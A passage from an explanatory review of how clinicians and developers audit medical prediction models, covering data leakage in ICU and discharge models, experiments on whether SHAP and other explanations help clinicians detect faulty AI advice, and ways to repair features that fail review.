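*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (Bogdan, Salim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case in 108 patients at one hospital, 71 of whom died in intensive care. One feature was the highest level of breathing support each patient received in the first 72 hours. The top level was a ventilator connected through a breathing tube. Of the 71 who died, 70 reached that level, compared with 4 of the 37 who survived.

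A rule that predicted death for everyone on such a ventilator and survival for everyone else would correctly classify 70 patients who died and 33 who survived, or 103 of the 108 patients. The researchers' logistic regression used this feature along with blood results on admission, other illnesses and changes in blood gases over 72 hours. At their chosen threshold, it also classified 103 patients correctly, but it made different mistakes.

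In Bogdan and colleagues' boosted tree model, breathing support dominated the SHAP values. A clinician could easily endorse that row of the summary plot, because patients on ventilators are usually very ill. But the feature recorded the highest level of support over 72 hours, which staff wouldn't know until the 72 hours had passed. It may also reflect decisions about how far to treat a dying patient. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on models without it. In the SHAP analysis without breathing support, blood oxygen, acidity and LDH (a marker of tissue damage) ranked highest. The logistic regression without breathing support had an AUC of 0.895.

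This version looks much more like a description of the patient, but staff decisions still affected it. A blood gas result at 72 hours was available for 50 of the 71 patients who died and only 16 of the 37 who survived. Some results were missing because the patient had already died or moved to an ordinary ward, the two outcomes the model was supposed to predict. When the researchers added a feature for whether the 72-hour result existed, the AUC rose only slightly, to 0.907. Missing results were therefore probably not the main reason for the model's accuracy, but 108 patients are too few to be sure.

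Bogdan and colleagues also ran a common check for leakage. They shuffled the outcomes among the patients and evaluated the model again, and its AUC fell to about 0.55, close to chance. This check helps rule out certain programming mistakes, such as giving the model the outcomes of its test patients. It can't detect a feature that contains the outcome, such as "death certificate issued", because shuffling the outcomes breaks that feature's connection with death too. The researchers acknowledge that the check doesn't rule out information about care in their features.

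### Clues in the notes

Models that read doctors' notes can infer the outcome from a single word. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to look for such words. Their model predicted which of 1,956 spine surgery patients would go home the next day, not which would die. It used notes that the researchers had filtered by date to exclude any written too late.

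SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and words about timing. A note written on the day of surgery might say that the patient would probably go home the next day. That note would pass a date filter, but a model that relies on it is copying the doctor's plan. SHAP was useful here because it exposed a problem that filtering by date had missed.

The researchers then hid words in the training notes that were both among the most influential and on a list of discharge-related terms they had drawn up in advance. After retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and it found 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%. Its Brier score improved from 0.093 to 0.071, so its probabilities were more accurate overall. Cho and colleagues didn't compare this with hiding random words, so some of the improvement may not be due to their choice of words.

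The date filter may have left another clue. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they describe removing notes from the day before discharge onwards, though elsewhere they say all the notes came from the day of surgery. If the rule for longer stays let in later notes, those notes would show that the patient was still in hospital. The clue would be spread over many ordinary words, and none would look suspicious on a SHAP plot.

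### Why plausible features pass review

Palliative care's only flaw as a feature is its timing, which a summary plot doesn't show. It looks excellent on the plot because there is good reason to think it predicts death, it moves the prediction in the expected direction, and, as a yes/no feature, it has no curve for a reviewer to question.

Timing can be a problem even for a vital sign. Suppose a model uses each patient's lowest blood pressure. The lowest value in the first 24 hours is a fair measure of how ill the patient was that day, but the lowest value in the whole stay also covers the last hours of patients who died, when blood pressure usually collapses. In both cases, the row is labelled "lowest blood pressure" and the blue dots are on the right. The row might even look neater in the model with leakage, because the whole-stay value separates patients who died from survivors more cleanly.

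Cho and colleagues also trained models on coded data instead of notes, with AUCs of up to 0.95. SHAP showed that procedure codes and demographic features dominated the predictions. The researchers thought this suggested "clinically plausible reliance patterns". Reliance on procedure codes is plausible because a bigger operation means a longer recovery. But hospitals often finalise these codes for billing after the operation, and the paper doesn't report when they entered the record. If they were entered after discharge, a model running on the day of surgery wouldn't have them.

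Researchers can also find a plausible reason for an association in a surprising direction. In Alkam and colleagues' logistic regression, difficulty swallowing was associated with 43% lower odds of death. They suggest that staff may have intervened early or taken more care with feeding, in which case treatment would have reversed the expected association. Planned admissions had more than twice the odds of death of other admissions, which they attribute to sicker patients and more complex care. Either explanation could be right, but they tested neither. A coding error or a group of patients admitted for end-of-life care could also explain the result for planned admissions.

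Reviewers can ask the developers when each feature's value entered the record, and whether it would be there if staff hadn't already been worried about the patient. Lowest blood pressure in the first 24 hours would be recorded within a day for every patient. Palliative care would often be recorded late in the stay, and only for patients staff were already worried about. The developers could also take a sample of past patients, reconstruct exactly what was in the record at the planned prediction time, and run the model on that. In the palliative-care example, this would expose the leakage without anyone having to interpret a plot.

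### Signals nobody suspects

These questions work only for features that reviewers can see and understand. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can expose a false signal that the user doesn't already suspect. The researchers trained image models to rely on false signals. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a model could predict the age group from the tag instead of the bones. Other models relied on a stripe or a blurred background.

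The researchers tested three kinds of explanation, none of them SHAP: heat maps of the most influential parts of an image, scores for concepts that the user chooses, and lists of the most influential training images. When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps could show that a model relied on a visible tag, but they were unreliable for the blurred background. When the researchers looked only at images without the tag, as someone unaware of it might, the explanations gave no clear sign of a problem. The heat maps also caused false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

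Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanation gave a faulty model a median rating of 4. Those who saw explanations but weren't warned about false signals gave it a median of 3, so the explanations may have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those who saw the concept scores gave a median below 3.

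In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenged part of this conclusion. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple images for each kind of fault, then trained a separate program to tell from an explanation whether the model was faulty. In one set of tests with heat maps, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time on models it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on some images that didn't contain the false signal. The explanations therefore held useful information, but Cardozo and colleagues concluded that people often couldn't see it.

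This is encouraging for automated checks, but it would be hard to copy in a hospital. The program learned from dozens of models that the researchers already knew to be faulty or sound. A hospital usually has one mortality model and doesn't know whether it is faulty.

Neither study used tabular hospital records, and Adebayo and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other kinds of data. Summary plots have a clear advantage over heat maps because they name the feature in every row. A reviewer who had never thought about do-not-resuscitate orders would still see them listed.

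The urea levels of 0 in the pneumonia data are more like the blurred background. The false signal is mixed in with real measurements, under a feature name that any clinician would accept. To find it, someone has to suspect that the zeros aren't measurements and check the raw data.

Cho and colleagues' audit also depended on what they already suspected. They hid a word only if it had a high SHAP value and was already on their list. If the notes for patients about to go home often mentioned a particular transport company, its name could have been the most influential word in the model, and they would still have left it in.

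## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model

The people who rated dog-breed models had to decide whether to recommend the model itself, but clinicians in experiments on AI explanations rarely do. They usually see one patient at a time, with advice from a model, and the researchers record what they do next. These experiments can measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Acceptance is how far clinicians move towards the model's advice. Trust is how much they say they believe in the model. Accuracy is how close their final decisions come to the right answer. Fault detection is whether they notice that a model is unsafe and can point to the reason.

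Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient with pneumonia and asthma has a 20% risk of dying without intensive care. The model predicts 4% because it learned from patients who received intensive treatment because of their asthma. After reading a clear explanation, the doctor moves halfway to the model's prediction, settling on 12%, and may now trust the model more. If 20% was right, the doctor's estimate is now worse and the model's fault is still undetected.

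A clinical review is meant to find faults in the model, so the only direct test is whether clinicians find them. The accuracy of clinicians' decisions is more informative than their trust in the model or acceptance of its advice, but a doctor can get one patient right by ignoring the model without realising that it is dangerous for other patients.

### Following the advice

Researchers often measure acceptance with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the model's advice that a person moves after seeing it:

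weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood, the model recommends 6 and the doctor settles on 4, the weight of advice is (2 − 4) / (2 − 6) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the score is 0.5 whether the patient needed 6 units or 2.

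*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of ordering blood products before operations. They made each decision before and after seeing a model's recommendation, which came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. The average weight of advice, which measures how far clinicians moved toward the recommendation, was about 0.50 for the recommendation alone, 0.61 with SHAP values, and 0.73 with both SHAP values and the clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability scores rose in the same order.

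The effect varied between departments. The figure for emergency clinicians rose from 0.43 without an explanation to 0.69 with SHAP, while the figure for those in surgical departments rose only from 0.48 to 0.50. These subgroups are small, so the difference could be due to chance.

These scores do not measure whether the clinicians ordered the right amount of blood. If the model had been faulty, the same scores would mean that SHAP had made clinicians more likely to act on the model's mistakes.

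An explanation made no difference to doctors' acceptance of AI estimates in another experiment. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 doctors in Vienna to estimate the chance of survival of 59 critically ill patients from their records. The doctors believed two AI systems were helping them, only one of which gave explanations, but both showed the same predetermined figure for each patient. The explanation was a chart of influential factors, some real and some invented, with random values.

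The weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some doctors questioned particular factors on the chart, and Laxar and colleagues think this may have made them more sceptical. But when the researchers asked months later how much the doctors had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system with the chart and 4 to the one without. So doctors can remember an explained system as more trustworthy even when the explanation was partly fictional and had no clear effect on their decisions.

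Ratings can also predict behaviour poorly when the explanation is genuine. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. For each patient, a doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given in similar cases, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with its five top-ranked features.

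The AI recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL per hour compared with no advice, and the recommendation with features changed it by 85 mL per hour. The average change in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the features. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations.

These explanations would have been little help in finding a fault. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The five features were those on which the patient was most typical of the group. They help explain why the AI put a patient in that group, but not why it recommended those doses. Several doctors said the features didn't seem physiologically plausible. There is also no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy.

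### More accurate decisions

A study can test whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model only if some of the model's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the advice was correct in every case. Anyone who always followed it would have got a perfect score, so the gain isn't evidence that people could recognise bad advice.

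*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018) describes Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient under general anaesthetic will soon have low blood oxygen and shows how much each feature contributes to the risk. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations.

Anaesthetists predicted low oxygen better with Prescience than without it. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that doctors who currently anticipate 15% of these events could anticipate 30% with its help. But the anaesthetists got the predictions and explanations together, and no comparison group saw only the predictions, so we can't know how much of the improvement, if any, came from the explanations.

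Later research in anaesthesia has done little to answer this question. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* (Lopes, Rocha and Guimarães-Pereira, 2023) found only three studies on preventing low oxygen. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) still lists the lack of evidence from prospective trials as a critical gap.

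Researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation by showing the prediction first and adding the explanation later. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) did this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images unaided, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, which showed parts of earlier images that resembled the new one.

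The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). It might also be due to practice, because the explanations always came last.

The effect of explanations also varied widely from person to person. After seeing them, six of the ten became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital would struggle to select those people as reviewers.

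One participant whose error grew by 4.4 days stopped looking at the predictions and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought." This was a mistake, because the AI's average error was only 9.4 days. An unconvincing explanation can lead a clinician to reject a model that works well, and it could have the same effect on a review panel.

Other experiments with medical images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the added gain from heat maps wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

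In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), and the benefit wasn't related to their experience. As the title suggests, the explanations resembled a dermatologist's own, which may have made them easier to check than a heat map.

The largest of these experiments on SHAP and tabular data is mostly about finance. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about risk cases. They saw either no explanation or a bar chart and written reasons based on one of eight versions of SHAP. None of the eight made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made the participants more confident. If a hospital asked its reviewers how confident they felt, it might wrongly conclude that SHAP had improved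 the review.

### When the advice is wrong

Averaging results over good and bad advice can hide what happens when a model fails. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) therefore tested clinicians with deliberately faulty models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure.

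Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with biased predictions. The researchers randomly chose who would also see explanations, which were heat maps on chest X-rays. In an example from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

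Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that figure, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, the heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a 7.2-point improvement would leave about a third of the accuracy loss caused by the biased model.

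The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy rather than fault detection, so a clinician who noticed that a heat map highlighted the wrong area but still couldn't work out the diagnosis would have scored no better than one who noticed nothing. Three cases also give clinicians very little chance to recognise a pattern.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared how doctors and the public respond to wrong AI advice. In the first part, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's prediction alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

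| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a language model's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This would be expected if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them to judge it.

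The written explanations still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. They raised accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the AI had been right only half the time and the effects in the table had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points with the written explanations and by 3 with the prediction alone. So an explanation that improves accuracy in an experiment with a good model can still make a bad model more harmful.

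In the second part, 153 primary care doctors had to name the skin disease in each photograph. Their accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even if its advice came with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. This is encouraging, but the doctors' first answer without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice had little room to lower their accuracy.

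Doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. The difference between these gains wasn't statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). However, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had the written explanations.

Medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did. Both doctors and lay people also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most performed worst without AI. These results support putting experienced clinicians on a review panel and having them write down their expectations before they see the plot.

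Experience isn't always enough to catch bad advice, though. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite an experiment on choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations didn't keep deliberately poor recommendations from misleading clinicians.

A student thesis by Orlowska reports that clinicians who saw explanations followed a COVID-19 model's predictions 86% of the time, although the model was right in only half of the cases. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they must have followed at least 72% of the wrong ones. The thesis compares kinds of explanation only with each other, so the clinicians might have followed the model just as often without any explanation.

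It may be hard to predict which doctors will miss a bad recommendation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which doctors prescribed for patients with sepsis and then saw safe or unsafe AI recommendations. They changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials. Doctors whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation.

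### How far these results apply to a summary plot

None of these experiments gave clinicians a summary plot and asked them to review a model before a hospital used it. The heat map results are probably the least relevant to that kind of review. A clinician who saw a bright patch over an elderly patient's bones might not realise that the model was estimating age, whereas a summary plot would have a row for age.

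But a clinician might not spot the fault from that row. Older people get pneumonia more often, so a clinician would expect red dots on the right and probably endorse them. The biased model was faulty because it used age in place of signs of pneumonia. A reviewer could discover this only by noticing that the rows for those signs were almost flat or missing.

In the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Hou and Wang, a separate language model wrote the explanations after the diagnostic or mortality model had made its prediction. SHAP values are instead calculated from the model under review, so a bad feature can at least show up on the plot.

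The risk returns if developers add a clinical interpretation to the plot. In the blood-ordering experiment, adding such an interpretation raised the weight of advice from 0.61 to 0.73. On a review panel, it might persuade clinicians to accept a row they would otherwise have questioned. Developers can avoid this by withholding their interpretation until the reviewers have recorded their own.

The experiments with SHAP charts for single cases are more relevant, but a review panel's situation is different. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and disregard a prediction that looks wrong, but a panel has no patient to examine, so it may have no way to correct a misreading of the plot. The panel does have more time, and it can see patterns across thousands of patients that no single case would reveal.

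Rago and colleagues found that people's responses often depended more on whether an explanation was text or a chart than on its content. Results from a bar chart with five or six features may therefore not apply to a SHAP summary plot with thousands of dots.

The experiments are good evidence that showing clinicians a fault in a model isn't enough to make them act on it, but much weaker evidence about how often a careful panel would miss one.

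### Experiments with planted faults

The most direct test would be to plant a bad feature in a mortality model, or another risk model that uses tabular patient records, and ask clinicians to find it. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published, though several similar ones have.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested whether online workers could find a planted fault in a tabular model. The fault involved missing values, one of the problems data scientists often overlooked in the *Interpreting Interpretability* study. Workers who saw SHAP explanations, or the curves of a transparent additive model, consistently did better than those who saw LIME explanations or only the model's predictions.

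The researchers also simulated users with a program that tried to detect the fault from the explanations. They concluded that a small number of cases didn't contain enough information to reveal it. That is a good reason to review many patients at once, as a summary plot allows. But the workers weren't clinicians, and finding a problem with missing values may take little medical knowledge, so a fault involving palliative care or asthma would be a harder test.

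Tajgardoon and colleagues asked physicians to judge features from a tabular model, and some of the explanations were fake. But the fake explanations misdescribed a model that was working normally, so the physicians weren't looking for a fault in the model. Laxar and colleagues showed doctors invented factors but didn't ask them to decide whether the system was fit for use.

The clinicians who questioned long hospital stays in the COPD readmission model found a real fault with the help of a plot. This proves that plots can help clinicians find faults, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many faults other panels have missed.

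### How researchers could test summary plots

Researchers could begin by training several mortality models on the same hospital records and building a fault into half of them. One faulty model might use palliative-care entries from the whole stay. A second might treat unmeasured blood tests as zeros, and a third might predict a lower risk for patients with asthma because of the treatment they received. The faulty and sound models would need similar AUCs, since reviewers might otherwise spot a model with leakage by its suspiciously high AUC.

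A separate group of experts, with full access to the data, would first confirm that each fault was real and would matter for the model's stated purpose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues did something similar for *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a simulation in which 19 intensive-care doctors received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of what was safe.

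The researchers would then randomly assign clinicians to one of three groups:

1. A description of the model, its performance scores and a full list of its features.
2. The same material and a summary plot.
3. The same material, a summary plot, dependence plots and a note of when staff record each feature.

Every group needs the list of features. Otherwise, the groups with plots might find more faults just because they had read the feature names, which a hospital can print without using SHAP. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the extra information helps with faults that a summary plot can't reveal, such as leakage from entries made late in the stay.

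Each clinician would review several models without knowing how many were faulty. They would decide whether to approve each model for a stated purpose and name any feature they objected to, with a reason. The researchers could also warn half of the clinicians in each group to expect faults, because a warning changed how some people rated a faulty model in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, and a real panel may not get a warning.

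The results would have to include false alarms. Suppose the experiment produced these figures:

| | Faulty models rejected | Sound models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | 40% | 10% |
| Feature list and summary plot | 60% | 50% |

Reviewers with the plot caught more of the faulty models, but they also rejected half of the sound ones. The difference between their rejection rates for faulty and sound models fell from 30 points to 10, so the plot made them more suspicious but worse at telling the two apart. The researchers should also check why reviewers rejected each model, because a clinician who rejects the palliative-care model over the shape of its age curve hasn't found the fault.

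If each clinician reviewed one faulty model, the researchers would need just under 100 clinicians per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 40% to 60%. That is feasible, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457. If each clinician reviewed several faulty models, the researchers would need fewer clinicians, but the reduction would be limited because one person's answers tend to be similar.

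Hospitals usually make these decisions in meetings, so the researchers could have the clinicians review the same models again in panels of five. Discussion might help a panel find faults that most of its members had missed, but it might also lead the only member who had spotted a fault to drop the objection.

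## What happens after a feature fails review

If a reviewer's objection stands after the meeting, the hospital has to decide what to do about the feature. The developers can remove it, constrain it, correct the data behind it or edit its effect by hand. The hospital can also limit what staff use the model for, or decide not to use the model. Any of these options can leave patients exposed to the danger that led to the objection.

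### Removing the feature

Removing a feature may not remove its information from the model, because other features often carry the same information. In the invented asthma example, 5% of the 100 pneumonia patients with asthma died after intensive care, compared with 10% of the other 900 patients. Suppose the records also list inhaler prescriptions for 95 of the patients with asthma and only 5 of the others.

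The developers remove the asthma feature and retrain the model. It learns that patients with an inhaler rarely die, and predicts a risk of death of about 5.3% for them. The prediction barely changes for 95 of the 100 patients with asthma. On the summary plot, an inhaler row replaces the asthma row, and a review panel might well approve it.

| Repair | Predicted risk for a patient with asthma and an inhaler |
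|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Remove asthma | 5.3% |
| Remove asthma and inhaler prescriptions | 9.5% |
| Train only on patients without asthma | 10% |
| Record every patient with asthma as having died | 100% |

Caruana and colleagues list the second, fourth and fifth repairs in the table as options for the 1990s pneumonia networks, and point out that the fifth does not distinguish care from death. None of the repairs gives the 20% risk that these patients would face without intensive care, which is the figure a triage nurse needs.

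Real records contain many proxies too, so deleting the race column from them doesn't remove the information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that a boosted tree model could tell Black patients from White patients using only their vital signs, with an AUC of 0.74.

Removing a feature can change predictions in ways that the usual scores may not show. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares two versions of an emergency department model. The AUC was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without, and the overall accuracy was the same. But without race, the model identified 54% of the Black patients who were admitted, up from 43%, and raised more false alarms for Black patients. To see what removing a feature did, developers have to compare predictions before and after for each group.

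Retraining also affects the features that passed review. Caruana and colleagues warn that if developers add or remove a feature and retrain, the curves for correlated features change. The panel approved those rows for the old model, so it needs to see a new plot.

### Forcing the effect to run one way

Software for boosted trees usually lets developers require that a feature only raise, or only lower, the predicted risk. This achieves little for asthma, because asthma is associated with lower mortality in the records. A model that can only raise the risk for asthma therefore gives it no effect. The retrained model then uses the inhaler feature instead, as it did after asthma was removed.

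A rule like this suits measurements better, though often only over part of the range. For example, both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of a transparent additive model. One of its functions replaces a chosen stretch of a curve with the closest curve that never falls, giving more weight to values that more patients have.

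Suppose creatinine adds 0.6 to the log-odds for 300 patients with levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL, but only 0.4 for the 100 patients above 5. The closest curve that never falls gives both groups 0.55. This raises the predicted risk for the sickest patients, as the reviewer wanted, but lowers it for the other 300. A reviewer who worries mainly about missing sick patients should instead raise the group above 5 to 0.6 and leave the other group unchanged.

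### Correcting the data or the timing

If the records are wrong, the best fix is to correct them, as the COPD team could once it knew it had counted readmissions from the wrong date. But old data can't always be corrected. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) found in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* that a German hospital had changed its procedure for a blood clotting test in 2019. Nobody could remeasure the old samples, so the team dropped all five of the model's curves for that test.

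Correcting the prediction time can also show that the model never performed well. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial tool that reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from before they ordered a blood culture.

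### Editing the curve by hand

In a transparent additive model, developers can change one curve without changing the others. Because they don't retrain the model, the asthma effect can't shift to the inhaler curve. But if the model had already split the effect between the asthma and inhaler curves, developers have to edit both.

Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer to edit a model trained on Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, with advice from a physician. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk, and acknowledged that their true risk might be higher. They also found that the model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The physicians feared that this would deprive very old patients of care, so the team raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

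The age edit lowered the model's accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. It affected only 28 people, a disproportionate number of them women. Such an edit barely changes the overall score, so GAM Changer also reports accuracy for the affected patients alone and shows who they are.

Some edits are openly value judgements. In a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, very low blood pressure lowered the predicted risk. A physician edited the model to raise the risk for those readings, even though many were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a prostate cancer screening model differently, since false alarms do more harm there.

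Accuracy on old records is a poor way to judge edits like the one for asthma. If a clinician sets the risk for the 100 patients with asthma to 20%, which is right for triage, the model will predict 20 deaths where the records show 5, so its calibration will look worse. The 20% has to come from another source, such as older studies or a hospital with different practices.

People may disagree about what to edit, too. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt got a worse score than those with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, but two of those five removed it anyway. One of the two raised another worry: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer logs every edit and lets users reverse it, so an auditor can at least see what someone changed, though not whether the change was right.

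### Limiting the model's use, or withholding it

A hospital could keep the asthma model for planning beds and ban it from triage, but a low risk score on the screen might still sway staff.

Software can enforce some limits on a model's use. COMPOSER, a sepsis tool at two emergency departments in San Diego, labels a patient "indeterminate" if their record differs too much from its training data. A hospital could similarly block its pneumonia model from scoring patients with asthma. Those patients would then need another route to intensive care, and the block would not protect anyone from a fault the panel had missed.

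Researchers withheld the pneumonia networks in the 1990s because they feared such undiscovered faults. But when a model is withheld, clinicians will use something else, perhaps their own judgement or an older score, which may perform worse. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, an established severity score predicted return to intensive care with an AUC of 0.607, compared with 0.680 for the new model after review. A panel should therefore compare a faulty model with whatever would replace it, rather than with a perfect one.

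### The case for starting with a transparent model

Many of these repairs are easier if people can read the model. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can read from the start, rather than explain complex ones, when the decisions are important.

Part of Rudin's argument is that an explanation perfectly faithful to the model would make the original model unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a reviewer can't tell where. When something goes wrong, the developers have to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation. Rudin also points out that clinicians and judges often know things that aren't in the database, and it's hard to adjust a risk estimate for that information without knowing what the model has already counted.

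Rudin's point about faithfulness applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which fit a second, simpler model. SHAP values add up exactly to the prediction, so they aren't approximate in that sense. But Rudin also complains that explanations leave out too much to show what a model is doing. This applies to one patient's SHAP values, which don't show the rest of a feature's curve.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as most hospital records. In a project on electrical faults in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

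Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how well an interpretable model performs. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take much more work and expertise to build.

Medical results mostly support the claim about accuracy, with some exceptions.

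| Prediction | Readable model (AUC) | Complex model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care within 3 days, Germany | Additive model, 0.680 | Boosted trees, 0.665 |
| The same, Boston | Additive model, 0.760 | Boosted trees, 0.772 |
| Death within 6 months, cancer patients | Logistic regression, 0.86 | Random forest, 0.88 |

The first two rows come from Hegselmann and colleagues. The third comes from *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019), which found no significant difference in AUC between the models. But when each model flagged the riskiest 2% of patients, 51% of those flagged by the random forest died within six months, compared with 45% for logistic regression. Among 1,000 patients, each model would flag 20, and about 10 of the random forest's flags would be correct, compared with 9 for logistic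 regression.

The kind of readable model matters. In the German data, logistic regression scored only 0.587. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees beat linear models on all three of their medical datasets. They also simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index. When the true relationship was curved, a linear model gave weight to irrelevant features to compensate for the curve it couldn't fit. Its coefficients were easy to read but pointed to the wrong features. An additive model can fit curves, so this problem is less of a concern for the type of model that Caruana and colleagues used.

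### How readable are they?

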